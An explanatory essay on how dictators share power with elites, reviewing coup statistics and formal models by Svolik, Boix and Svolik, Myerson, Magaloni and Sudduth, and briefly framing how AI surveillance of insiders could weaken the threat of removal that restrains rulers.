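# Elite power-sharing in dictatorships and the effect of AI surveillance on it

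## Who removes dictators, and why do dictators need allies?

In elite power-sharing, a dictator gives the people who keep him in office an agreed share of the benefits and decisions of rule. He has good reason to, because they are also the people most likely to remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) studied dictators who lost power by force between 1946 and 2008 and could classify how 303 of them fell. Members of the dictator's own regime removed 205 of the 303, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, public pressure to democratise brought down 30, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

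Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups. He defines a coup as the forced removal of a leader by any regime insider, military or civilian, so ministers who force their leader to resign count, as does a general who arrests him. Removal by the inner circle is usually called a palace coup. In everyday use, "coup" often suggests a military takeover, and a count of those alone would be lower. The wider definition suits the question of who removes dictators because civilian insiders can also force them from office.

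The 68 per cent figure covers only forced exits. It excludes dictators who died of natural causes or handed over to a successor under the regime's own rules, so it is not the probability that a particular dictator will lose power in a coup. "Insider" also covers people of very different rank. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military junta in the capital, Niamey, in what ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) described as a mutiny by young soldiers. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, connects the attempt to the junta's failing war against jihadist insurgents, in which lower-ranking officers take the losses and have little influence over how the army fights. Such men serve in the regime's army but are hardly part of the small group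 that bargains with the ruler over who gets what. Senior officers lead more coups than any other group, but junior and mid-ranking soldiers lead a substantial share, so some of Svolik's 205 cases probably had more to do with discontent in the lower ranks than with disputes between the ruler and his close allies.

Other data also show that coups are the most common way leaders lose office irregularly, though the totals differ. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on how leaders gain and lose office unconstitutionally, reports that coups made up more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 in Archigos, a dataset of political leaders. That total is smaller than Svolik's even though it covers a longer period, so the coding rules clearly matter a good deal and the exact percentage is not reliable.

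### Are coups becoming rarer?

The largest current list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which runs from 1945 to early 2026 and holds 1,161 events: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It covers every country, including democracies, so its total does not update Svolik's. The political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) began a narrower list in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and still maintain it. They count only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and they treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), which links to their work, counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. The Cline Center's list still has 880 events without the conspiracies,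 so most of the gap comes from how each team defines a coup.

Coups are rarer than at their height but more common than ten years ago. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, and four or five attempts a year after 2010. By the mid-2010s, almost no coups succeeded. The Zimbabwean army's seizure of power from Robert Mugabe in November 2017 was the first successful coup anywhere in three years (Pew Research Center, 2017).

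Coups then revived, almost entirely in Africa. In allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab*, John Chin, who leads the team behind the Colpus dataset of coups, counted ten successful coups in eight African countries between 2020 and October 2025, even though the worldwide trend was still downward. Within weeks, senior officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed their president, and allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* put the count at eleven, or about two a year. Soldiers in Benin attempted a coup in December 2025 but failed within a day. Coups have become rare in Latin America, where they were once frequent. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback*, written in 2022, found only one successful coup in the Americas since 1991.

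A fall in the number of coups is weak evidence that dictators have less to fear from their insiders. Coups can be rare because nobody around the ruler is strong enough to try one, or because the ruler knows that someone is and acts to prevent it.

### Two problems and two conditions

Svolik divides a dictator's problems into two kinds. The problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between the regime and the masses it rules. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the conflict between the dictator and the elite with whom he rules. Insiders brought about more than three times as many of the 303 forced exits as uprisings and public pressure, which together account for 62. Older depictions of dictatorship as a tyrant against a crowd include only the problem of control.

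Svolik traces both problems to two conditions that set dictatorships apart from other political systems. No independent authority can enforce agreements among the people who matter, and violence is always available as the final means of settling their disputes. Authoritarian politics, he writes, "takes place in the shadow of betrayal and violence." In a working democracy, a party leader whose coalition partner breaks their agreement can bring down the government in parliament, take a breach of the constitution to court, or wait for the next election. A general in a dictatorship has none of these options. The judges and any electoral commission owe their posts to the ruler. The general commands a division of troops, the ruler has a presidential guard, and each knows the other could use force.

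The two problems also make each other worse. A ruler who expects unrest needs soldiers and police to put it down, and the more he relies on them, the more they can ask of him.

### A promise that is hard to believe

A dictator needs other people to command the regiments, collect taxes, run the provinces and decide what goes on the evening news. The ruling coalition consists of the dictator and his allies, the supporters who together with him hold enough power to keep the regime in place. These allies could support somebody else, so he has to make supporting him worthwhile. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2022), a review of the research, describes what a cabinet post can bring, including a large salary, often a house and cars, and control over government contracts that a minister can pass to relatives and supporters. (This is Robert Powell, not the Jonathan Powell of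 the coup list.) Allies may also want a say in policy, partly because they care about the policy itself and partly because taking part in decisions lets them protect their own share.

Suppose a colonel asks a general to help him seize power, and offers him the defence ministry and a share of the oil contracts in return. The colonel means it at the time, or at least he needs the general too badly to cheat him. Two years later the colonel is president. He has put his own men in charge of the palace guard and has met younger officers who would do the general's job for less. Dismissing the general would now free up the ministry and his share of the oil money, and the general could not sue to enforce the deal. The general could foresee all of this when he was deciding whether to risk his life by helping the colonel.

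Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because one side would gain from making a binding promise but has no way to make one. It hurts the ruler as well as the ally. If the general could trust the offer, the colonel could use it to secure his loyalty. Because he can't, the general may ask for more up front, keep his own troops close, or listen when a rival approaches him. Even if the colonel is sincere, the general can't check what the colonel will want in two years.

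The promise would be believable if the ruler stood to lose something by breaking it. Meng and colleagues base their definition of power-sharing on this point. For them, the ruler must hand out money and offices, and the deal must also shift power, so that he would suffer for going back on his word. They call a deal without that shift a pure spoils transfer. Their example is the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens get well-paid public jobs and in return give up political organisation, but gain no hold over the ruler. Meng and colleagues complain that most definitions in the field stop at the division of spoils, and they quote one of Svolik's among them. They disagree with Svolik less than it seems, because his theory does contain an enforcement mechanism, the allies' ability to remove the ruler. He uses a formal model to work out how far that ability can restrain the ruler.

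Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways of enforcing a deal, the first of which is through institutions. A ruler can give a party committee or a legislature real control over part of the agenda. Before, his allies had to make an effort to get anything from him, but now he must make an effort to take that control back. However, a ruler who can ignore the constitution can usually ignore the committee too, so institutions tend to be least able to support a promise where rulers most need to make one. Where institutions are strong, the ruler instead risks a small concession growing until he has given away far more than he intended.

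The second way is force. An ally who commands troops can himself punish the ruler for breaking a promise, which gives the ruler a reason to keep it. But the ally can also use those troops to overthrow the ruler. In Madagascar, an elite army unit helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in the coup of March 2009. In October 2025, after weeks of street protest, the same unit sided with the protesters and forced him to flee. A ruler who thinks ahead will therefore share power only when his allies are able to hurt him if he refuses and willing to leave him alone if he agrees, and when he prefers a smaller share and reduced authority to the risk of fighting them.

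Dictators struggle to make credible promises to share power, but this commitment problem appears less severe in some regimes than in others. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine collected data on African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by victorious rebels rarely broke down and experienced fewer coups than other dictatorships. Rebel leaders were also more likely than other rulers to appoint a defence minister, usually a senior comrade from the war, rather than leave the post unfilled or keep it for themselves. Meng and Paine argue that a long war forces a rebel leader to delegate to his commanders, and that years of dealing with one another give both sides grounds for trust once they hold the state. This is not much help to rulers who came to power another way, because they lack that wartime history with their generals.

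### Contested, established and personalist rule

Svolik calls any attempt by allies to remove the dictator an allies' rebellion. Most of the time, the rebellion itself matters less than whether the dictator believes it could happen. A threat is credible when the other side believes that those making it would carry it out and have a real chance of success.

A dictatorship in which allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader is a contested autocracy. The Soviet Union was one under Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues in the party leadership forced him into retirement in October 1964. In an established autocracy, the leader has become too strong for his allies to threaten. Joseph Stalin had reached that position by the end of the 1930s, after the arrest and execution of much of the party and army elite, and he kept it until his death in 1953. Both men led the same party in the same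 state, so formal institutions alone cannot explain the difference. The other half of Svolik's theory explains how a ruler moves from contested to established autocracy, usually by small steps that his allies fail to stop in time.

Under personalist rule, one person controls appointments, policy and the security forces without effective restraint from allies. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, appointed and dismissed ministers and generals much as he pleased, and it took a rebel army with foreign backing to drive him out. Personalist rule and established autocracy usually go together, because a leader whom nobody can threaten has little cause to accept restraint. But a leader can gain a lot of personal control before he is safe from removal. In Niger, the junta's leader, Abdourahamane Tchiani, made himself transitional president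 in 2025, which extended military rule to at least 2030, and officers with personal ties to him moved into sensitive posts. He had gathered a great deal of power by August 2026, and soldiers still tried to take it from him.

Allies can enforce a bargain with a ruler only if they can organise against him before he finds out. AI monitoring would use software to analyse the messages, calls, movements and payments of ministers, generals and security chiefs, and estimate how likely each person is to turn against the leader, a task known as loyalty prediction. A ruler who could detect every plot at its first conversation might no longer need to keep his promises to his allies.

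## How does the threat of removal restrain a dictator?

No single ally is strong enough to remove a dictator who breaks his bargain, and each has to decide whether to rebel without knowing how many others will. Boix and Svolik (2013) model this problem formally in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*. They conclude that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help a dictator share power with his allies, but only while the allies can credibly threaten rebellion.

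### How many allies have to join?

In the model, the ruler holds a share λ of all the power in the country. Power means whatever would decide a fight over the government, such as soldiers, money or control of a province. Many notables hold the rest, each with only a small share. The ruler needs a share κ0 to govern. Since λ is smaller than κ0, he recruits notables as allies until their combined share makes up the difference, κ0 − λ.

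Regimes are stronger in some years than in others, so the model also contains κt, the share of power that the ruler turns out to need in period t. A high κt means a weak regime. After a lost war he may need nearly all his allies to stay in office, while in a quiet year he could lose most of them. An allies' rebellion succeeds if the proportion of allies who join it is greater than

(κ0 − κt) / (κ0 − λ)

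The top of the fraction is the power the ruler can lose in that period and stay in power, and the bottom is all the power his allies hold. Suppose λ is 0.2 and κ0 is 0.8, so the allies hold 0.6. If κt is 0.5, the ruler can lose 0.3, and more than half of the allies must join to remove him. If κt is 0.65, a little over a quarter of them is enough.

### Guessing what the others will do

An ally takes a risk whether he stays loyal or rebels. A loyal ally receives bI if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. A rebel receives bC, the challenger's offer, if the rebellion succeeds and suffers the punishment r if it fails.

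If all the allies knew κt exactly, general rebellion and general loyalty could both be equilibria, meaning that no ally would gain by acting differently from the rest. For example, if κt were 0.5, an ally who was sure that 60 per cent of the others would rebel should join them, but one who was sure that only 40 per cent would rebel should stay loyal. Pay and punishment do not determine which equilibrium occurs, so even if the dictator doubled his generals' salaries, a theorist could not conclude that they had become less likely to rebel.

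Boix and Svolik avoid this by assuming that each ally has a slightly different private impression of how strong the regime is. The assumption suits a dictatorship, where people discuss alternatives to the leader in secret, and a general and a finance minister hear different things. Economists call this kind of model a global game, and the small differences between impressions greatly affect its results.

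An ally who is convinced that κt is above 0.8 rebels whatever he expects the others to do, because the ruler would fall even if every ally stood by him. An ally with a slightly lower estimate knows that some of his colleagues probably have higher ones and will rebel, so he rebels too, and the ally just below him can reason in the same way. Similarly, an ally who is convinced that κt is below 0.2 stays loyal because the ruler could survive on his own power, and his expected loyalty gives allies with slightly higher estimates a reason to stay loyal too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single value, κ*. An ally rebels if his estimate of the regime's weakness is above κ*, and otherwise stays loyal.

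The value of κ* comes from an ally who stands exactly on the borderline. He has no reason to think that his own impression ranks high or low among the others, so he treats every possible turnout, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. For him the chance that the rebellion fails is therefore the same number as the proportion of allies it needs, (κ0 − κ*)/(κ0 − λ). He is indifferent when loyalty and rebellion have the same expected payoff, and solving for that point gives

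κ* = [λbC + κ0(bI + r)] / (bC + bI + r)

A higher κ* means the regime has to be weaker before the allies will move against the ruler. Greater rewards for loyalty (bI), harsher punishment (r) and a ruler who holds more power (λ) all raise κ*. A more generous challenger (bC) lowers it.

A ruler who cheats his allies pays them nothing, so bI is zero. If bC and r are both 1, the baseline values give a κ* of 0.5. Since κt is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a rebellion against a cheating ruler succeeds with probability φ = 1 − κ* = 0.5. Doubling the punishment to 2 lowers φ to 0.4, while doubling the challenger's offer instead raises it to 0.6.

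bI and r appear in the formula only as a sum, so a ruler can deter rebellion equally well by paying more or by punishing more. The two methods differ once he cheats his allies, because he then stops paying them but can still punish them. A ruler who relies on punishment therefore risks less by breaking his word, so his allies have less reason to believe him.

Boix and Svolik's 2009 working paper, *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, which grew into the article, assumes the allies are uncertain about the challenger's offer instead of the regime's strength. The model still has a single threshold that rises with pay and punishment, so the main result does not depend on which of the two the allies are unsure about.

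### When is the bargain worth keeping?

Suppose the ruler has promised his allies a share β of the benefits of rule. The total benefits are 1 in good times, which come with probability p, and 0 in a crisis.

In a good period, a ruler who keeps the bargain receives 1 − β and stays in office. If he cheats, he takes everything, but his allies rebel and he enjoys it only if he survives, which he does with probability 1 − φ. If he defeats them, he replaces the rebels and carries on under the same agreement. Let V be what it is worth to him to begin the next period in office, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be his patience. A ruler with a δ of 0.67 values a benefit next period at about two thirds of the same benefit today. He keeps the bargain if

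1 − β + δV ≥ (1 − φ)(1 + δV)

which simplifies to δV ≥ (β − φ)/φ. With a β of 0.7 and a φ of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.4, so he keeps his word if his future in office is worth at least 40 per cent of one good period's total benefits. If φ were larger than β, even a ruler who cared nothing for the future would pay, because cheating would cost him more on average in the current period than it gained him.

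Crises complicate this. The allies can see whether they have received their money, but only the ruler can see how much there was. When he announces that oil revenue has collapsed and nobody will get anything this year, he may be telling the truth or he may have moved the money abroad. If the allies always accepted the excuse, he would use it every year. To keep him honest they have to threaten a rebellion whenever he fails to pay, including when the crisis is real. The least patience he then needs to keep the bargain is

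(β − φ) / [(1 − φ)(β − φ(1 − p))]

With a p of 0.8 this comes to about 0.67.

### Why a politburo or a council helps

The allies would have less need to rebel if they could check what the ruler tells them. Boix and Svolik think the main contribution of politburos, ruling councils and legislatures is to make this possible. Allies who regularly review revenue and spending together, and whom the ruler must consult on major policies, can tell a real crisis from an invented one. Fixed rules about who attends and how the body decides also help, because everyone notices if the ruler stops calling meetings or keeps a member out, and the allies can treat that as a breach before any money goes missing.

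The model makes this as simple as possible by assuming that an institution shows the allies the exact size of the benefits. They then rebel only when the ruler has really cheated, and the least patience he needs falls to

(β − φ) / [β − φ + φp(1 − β)]

In the example this is about 0.63, compared with 0.67 without an institution. A ruler whose δ is 0.65 could therefore share power only with a council.

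That gap is narrow, but the council brings the ruler a larger benefit in the model. Without a council, a real crisis comes in one period out of five and leads to a rebellion that succeeds half the time. An honest ruler therefore has a 10 per cent chance in every period of losing office through a misunderstanding, and only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods. A council removes this risk. For a ruler with a δ of 0.8, this makes holding office worth 40 per cent more (V rises from 0.86 to 1.2), which explains why a dictator might willingly set up a body that limits him.

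Real councils are less informative than this. A ruler can show his politburo false accounts or hide the most valuable business from it. Boix and Svolik expect the same logic to hold if the institution gives allies imperfect but shared information, though its benefits would presumably shrink as the information got worse.

### Why institutions fail when the threat is empty

A council can tell the allies that the ruler has cheated, but it cannot punish him, so the information does them little good if they have no prospect of removing him. The table shows how much patience a ruler needs as the threat of removal weakens, with his allies' share and the frequency of crises held constant.

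| Chance that a rebellion against a cheating ruler succeeds (φ) | Patience needed without institutions | Patience needed with institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (baseline) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.35 (the ruler's own power λ grows from 0.2 to 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a ruler with a δ of 0.83 would keep his bargain only if he had an institution, so institutions can preserve power-sharing when power shifts moderately towards the ruler. As φ approaches zero, both columns approach 1, a level of patience that no ruler in the model has. In this framework, AI surveillance would affect power-sharing mainly by changing φ.

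The Soviet Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, is Boix and Svolik's main example of an institution that stopped restraining a dictator even though its formal rules stayed much the same. From 1919 until the purges of 1936 to 1938, its members generally made key decisions together and followed its procedures. After the purges, Stalin's colleagues could no longer remove him, and he decided important matters with a group of four to eight people whom he picked himself, often late at night and without minutes. Nobody elected them to this group or formally expelled them from it. After Stalin died in 1953, the Politburo went back to making decisions collectively.

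To separate the effect of the balance of power from that of Stalin's personality, Boix and Svolik look for times when the balance changed for reasons outside the Politburo. During the Second World War, Stalin's associates had to run large parts of the war effort and regained some independence, and he attacked several of them politically as soon as the war ended. Later, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, the others met without him 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. Once among equals, the same people who had no working rules under Stalin set up committees with clear membership, agendas and areas of responsibility. This is good evidence that the imbalance of power had stopped the Politburo from functioning. But it comes from a single country, and people with a state to run might have organized their work this way in any case.

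Mexico had more than 50 presidents in the first four decades after independence in 1821, or roughly one every nine months. In 1929 its leaders founded the party that became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which peacefully replaced its presidents every six years for most of the century.

### Do the data support the model?

Boix and Svolik also tested their ideas on dictatorships between 1950 and 1999. Institutions were common in this period. The proportion of dictatorships with a legislature fell below 60 per cent only in the mid-1970s, and between 80 and 90 per cent had at least one political party from 1950 to 1990.

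One prediction is that legislatures disappear when power shifts towards the ruler. Nobody can measure λ directly, so Boix and Svolik used two substitutes, the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War. A country that earns its foreign income from a few exports, such as oil or copper, gives its ruler money he can control without much help from his allies. The end of the Cold War took away foreign support that had kept many rulers strong. As predicted, legislatures were less common where exports were concentrated and more common after the Cold War. The other prediction is that leaders with institutions last longer and are less likely to fall in an economic downturn, and the data on leaders' time in office were consistent with this.

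The substitutes are weak. Countries with concentrated exports differ from others in many ways, including how poor they are and how exposed to swings in world prices. The Cold War ended for every dictator at once, and much else changed at the same time. Magaloni (2008, *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*) points out that Western donors began to demand elections in return for aid, and that many autocrats held them to get the money. A ruler might also open a legislature to please donors, even if his allies were no stronger than before.

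A legislature that exists on paper is also a poor measure of power-sharing, as the Politburo under Stalin shows. If, as the theory holds, institutions work only where allies are strong, then leaders with working institutions also face stronger allies, and a simple comparison of leaders' survival cannot separate the effect of the institutions from that of the allies' strength. The data are compatible with the model but do not test the link between φ and the ruler's behaviour, which matters most here.

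### Could institutions create the threat themselves?

In Boix and Svolik's account, the allies' ability to rebel exists before any institution does. Others think institutions help to produce it. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) starts from the same commitment problem that the colonel and the general face. In Myerson's model, a leader needs his captains only when a challenger appears, but has to keep paying them between challenges.

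If each captain deals with the leader separately, the others never hear when he cheats one of them, so he can lose only that captain's support. Myerson's solution is a court, in the old sense of a place where a ruler's chief supporters regularly gather. There the captains can find out how the leader has treated each of them, and even if one is merely absent without explanation, the rest know that something is wrong. Because they can then all withdraw their support at once, cheating one captain is as dangerous for the leader as cheating all of them.

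Myerson gives a numerical example in which ruling is worth 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Competing leaders each end up with 30 captains, who each receive 2.5 a year and together take 83 per cent of the revenue. If a court could only leave a cheating leader without support when the next challenger came, he could keep the whole 90 until then and expect a total value of 360. The most he could get from paying any number of captains is about 109. He would therefore cheat, and the captains, foreseeing this, would not fight for him. A court that can depose him immediately reduces the value of cheating to zero. This makes his promise to pay the captains believable, so a leader who wants power has reason to create a body that can remove him.

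The captains' shared expectations determine what they count as cheating. Myerson borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, which is anything that draws everyone's attention to one of several possible equilibria and so makes it the sensible one to choose. If the captains all expect one another to desert a leader who seizes a colleague's land, each has reason to desert him when he does. A written constitution can restrain a ruler in the same way if his supporters see a violation of it as an attack on one of themselves.

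A ruling party may work in a similar way. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a model by Gehlbach and Keefer in which party members learn when the leadership takes another member's property, and have an interest in protecting one another. When the leadership takes an outsider's property, nobody else finds out.

Magaloni argues that parties have a different role, which is to make promises about the future believable. She imagines a rival who can either work within the regime or build a subversive organisation of his own. If he works within the regime, he is harmless, so the dictator can save money by giving him nothing. If he builds the organisation and becomes strong enough to win, paying him will not stop him, because he can take the money and rebel anyway.

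Magaloni's solution is for the dictator to let a party control appointments. An official who receives nothing this year can still expect a governorship later and a ministry after that, if the party lasts and actually decides who gets which job. Regular succession gives the most ambitious officials a reason to wait for their turn to lead instead of planning a coup. Plutarco Elías Calles, the founder of Mexico's ruling party, could persuade other powerful commanders to join because he offered not to seek re-election. Magaloni also argues that multiparty elections strengthen the elite against the dictator, since a discontented minister can leave and run against him, which is less risky than a coup. Boix and Svolik's model doesn't include this peaceful way of punishing the dictator.

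Magaloni's figures for 1950 to 2000 show that party regimes lasted much longer than military ones. Half of military regimes had ended within five years and more than 90 per cent within ten, while 95 per cent of single-party regimes survived beyond ten years, as did about 75 per cent of regimes whose ruling party allowed others to compete. The size of the gap is less certain, because yearly rates in the same article imply a smaller one. Single-party regimes remained single-party from one year to the next in 95.0 per cent of cases, and military regimes remained military in 89.6 per cent. If those rates were constant, about 60 per cent of single-party regimes and 33 per cent of military ones would last ten years. Party regimes lasted longer on both measures, but strong parties may also form more easily where a ruler faces weak opponents, and Magaloni does not try to explain how successful parties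 arise.

### How much depends on belief?

Boix and Svolik accept that shared expectations could in principle coordinate a rebellion, but they doubt that expectations usually decide the outcome, because the stakes are so high. A general who may be shot for choosing wrongly will consider how many troops each side has and what each side offers rather than rely on a custom of the court. Their global game supports this view. Once allies have slightly different private information, the game has only one equilibrium, so they do not need a focal point to choose between equilibria.

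Allies' beliefs about one another still matter in Boix and Svolik's account. Its single equilibrium depends on allies learning about the regime mostly in private. A clear enough public signal can bring back several equilibria in such games, and a council meeting where everyone sees the ruler caught in a lie is a very public signal. Boix and Svolik also need the allies to share an understanding of when a rebellion is under way. In their working paper, an ally whom the ruler has paid ignores challengers as long as the other allies do, and all of them start to consider a challenger's offer once the ruler fails to pay. This convention closely resembles those in Myerson's court. Beliefs mattered even in the failed attempt to remove Khrushchev in 1957, where Boix and Svolik list the wish to be on the winning side among the participants' main concerns.

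A simpler objection to Magaloni's account is that a dictator who has given the party control of appointments can try to take it back. She replies that too many purges would destroy officials' trust in the party and push them towards conspiracy, but this deters the dictator only if their conspiracies might succeed. The restraint in her theory thus also depends on a threat of removal. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain leaders only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources. On this view, a party might restrain a leader by putting a rival in charge of a ministry with its own budget and staff, but not by merely handing out titles.

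The two sides differ most over what happens if a ruler stops his allies from talking to one another but leaves them their troops and money. Myerson thinks this removes almost all of the restraint, because each captain again deals with the leader alone. In his reading, the terror of Stalin and Ivan the Terrible spread so much suspicion that nobody could organise against them. He considers such cases exceptional, because supporters who had foreseen them would never have helped the tyrant to power. In Boix and Svolik's model, the allies could still rebel without speaking, each acting on his own impression of the regime's weakness, but they would find it harder to know whether the ruler had cheated. Stalin's rule doesn't show which view is right, because he took away his colleagues' independent power as well as terrifying them into silence.

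## How do some dictators escape the threat?

A new dictator is usually first among equals, but a few later reach a point where nobody around them can remove them. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) presents a model of how this happens. In this model, the ruler can shift the balance of power between ruler and allies, which Svolik's later model with Boix takes as given.

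### Grabs too small to fight over

In each period the ruler can keep to the bargain or try to take more power than it allows him. He might put a cousin in charge of the capital's garrison, or tell the secret police to report to his private office instead of the cabinet. His allies see only an ambiguous sign of his intentions, since a ruler might also replace a garrison commander for drinking. They then decide whether to rebel, knowing that a rebellion is damaging and may fail. If they do nothing and the ruler was in fact taking more power, he starts the next period stronger, and a rebellion against him is less likely to succeed.

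A power grab strengthens the dictator only after some delay. At first his allies are as strong as before, so he would never try one if they could always detect it as it happened.

The allies' doubt helps the ruler, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that he is trying to grab power this month. A power grab produces a suspicious appointment 80 per cent of the time, and ordinary administration produces one 30 per cent of the time. After a suspicious appointment, the chance that he is grabbing power is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or 53 per cent. If the allies rebelled, they would be risking their lives over a single garrison, with only slightly better than even odds that they were right about him. They could threaten to rebel at every suspicious appointment, which would deter him if he believed it. But they would then have to fight an honest ruler in three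 months out of ten, and he can guess that they would back down.

Each power grab that goes unpunished makes the next one safer. Suppose a ruler becomes too strong for his allies to remove after five grabs, and the chance that they remove him is 40 per cent at the first, then 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent as he grows stronger. His chance of completing all five is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 29 per cent. About seven in ten such rulers would lose office, most of them at the first or second grab. The rest would become established autocrats and no longer have to disguise what they are doing.

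The theory predicts that the risk of a coup is high in a dictator's early years and falls the longer he stays. Most dictators should therefore have short tenures and a few should have very long ones, even in countries with similar institutions. Those who last for decades should mostly leave through natural death, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion, because their allies can no longer remove them. *And Then There Was One!*, the chapter on the path to personal dictatorship in Svolik's (2012) book, opens with Montesquieu's remark that monarchies decay when a prince "insensibly" deprives cities of their privileges, and then turns to Stalin's gradual rise.

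A falling risk of coups is not strong evidence for the theory, however, because the average risk would fall even if no ruler gained power. Suppose half of all new dictators are weak, with a 30 per cent risk of a coup each year, and the other half are strong, with a 5 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 17.5 per cent. After five years it is below 10 per cent, because coups have removed most of the weak dictators. To find out whether rulers accumulate power, researchers have to look at what rulers do to their allies and when.

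### Removing rivals in the open

Many of the steps that make a ruler safer are hard to hide. Kim Jong-un, for example, dismissed his powerful uncle, Jang Song-thaek, at a party meeting in 2013. A ruler may even want an audience, since a public dismissal marks the victim as a loser and scares off anyone who was thinking of following him. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that Svolik's reliance on secrecy doesn't explain why allies put up with moves they can see.

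Some rulers try to escape the threat and fail. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister of Pakistan, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to obey the replacement and arrested Sharif within 17 hours. (Sharif was an elected leader, but a dictator would have faced the same problem.) A purge is most likely to set off a coup when the threat of one is already greatest, which is also when a ruler most needs to purge. These cases therefore count against an older view that rulers purge most at such times.

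Sudduth's answer is that rulers purge when their allies are weak for the time being. Her model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how hard to purge, and the elite, which acts as a single player, either attempts a coup at once or waits. A coup now would succeed with probability p1. Without a purge, a coup in the second period would succeed with probability p2, but a purge of size c reduces this to

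p2 / (1 + c)

If the elite waits, the ruler offers it a share of the benefits in the second period, just large enough to make a coup not worth attempting. The elite is therefore willing to wait as long as its chance later is at least as good as its chance now, and the largest purge it will tolerate is

c = p2/p1 − 1

Suppose the elite's chance of winning a coup is 0.2 now (p1) and 0.5 later (p2), perhaps because the army is in disarray this year and will recover. The officers hold back now because they expect that recovery. The ruler chooses the largest purge they will tolerate, 1.5, which cuts their later chance to 0.2 and so removes the whole recovery. If winning a coup is worth 0.8 of the total benefits, he would have had to give the elite 40 per cent of them without a purge, but gives only 16 per cent after one. He goes ahead if he loses less from the purge than the extra 24 per cent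 he keeps.

When p1 is greater than p2, the elite is stronger now than it will be later, and even the smallest purge is unsafe for the dictator. The model therefore predicts more purges as the danger of a coup falls.

Sudduth mainly corrects Svolik on why allies' strength changes. In his 2009 model, only the ruler's own power grabs change it, so it can only fall, and allies who clearly saw a grab would have every reason to resist immediately. Sudduth lets outside events, such as an economic crisis or a foreign threat, change it too, so waiting can make sense even for allies who see everything. She accepts that secrecy explains some purges. A ruler could use both methods, publicly dismissing a general when the ruler's position is strong and quietly moving a cousin into the garrison when it is weak.

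To test the idea, she needed to know when elites are temporarily weak. She argues that they are weakest just after a successful coup, because it has shown everyone that enough armed men support the new leader. An officer who was unsure what his colleagues thought now assumes that a plot against the leader would fail. After a few years, nobody can be certain that the same people would still support the leader. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had carried it out with him. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted his own coup, but other officers refused to join and Nimeiry had him executed.

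Sudduth used news reports to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She counted a dismissal or demotion as a purge if the person had access to armed force, including as defence or interior minister, and was a popular rival, had criticised the leader's policy or was suspected of plotting. She left out officers who had fought against the leader during the coup that brought him to power. Purges took place in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten.

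For roughly their first three years, leaders who took power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of another coup. They were also more likely to purge than other leaders for about their first six years. Leaders who came to power in other ways faced their highest coup risk and purged least at the start. Sudduth also found that leaders purged more, and targeted higher-ranking officers, when their estimated coup risk was lower than normal for their country.

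The difference between the two groups is the most convincing evidence. If new leaders purged mainly to prove something to their supporters, those who came to power peacefully should also purge early. The test based on estimated risk is weaker, because the estimates come from a statistical model and a dictator may have judged his own danger differently. A low risk could also reflect a ruler's lasting strength rather than a passing opportunity. Sudduth and Bell, in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, found that leaders are better protected against most kinds of forced removal when a strong and loyal group of supporters helps them overthrow the whole previous regime. A leader who takes over an existing army and replaces only the man at the top starts out less secure.

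### What a ruler learns from a failed coup

Muammar Gaddafi at first ruled Libya through a council of twelve officers who had taken power together in 1969. By 1974 he had given up the premiership and his remaining administrative duties, and his power seemed to be declining. In 1975 some members of the council and several army officers attempted a coup but failed. Gaddafi purged the council down to five members and abolished it two years later. Men from his tribe, and later his family, began to fill sensitive posts in the army and security services.

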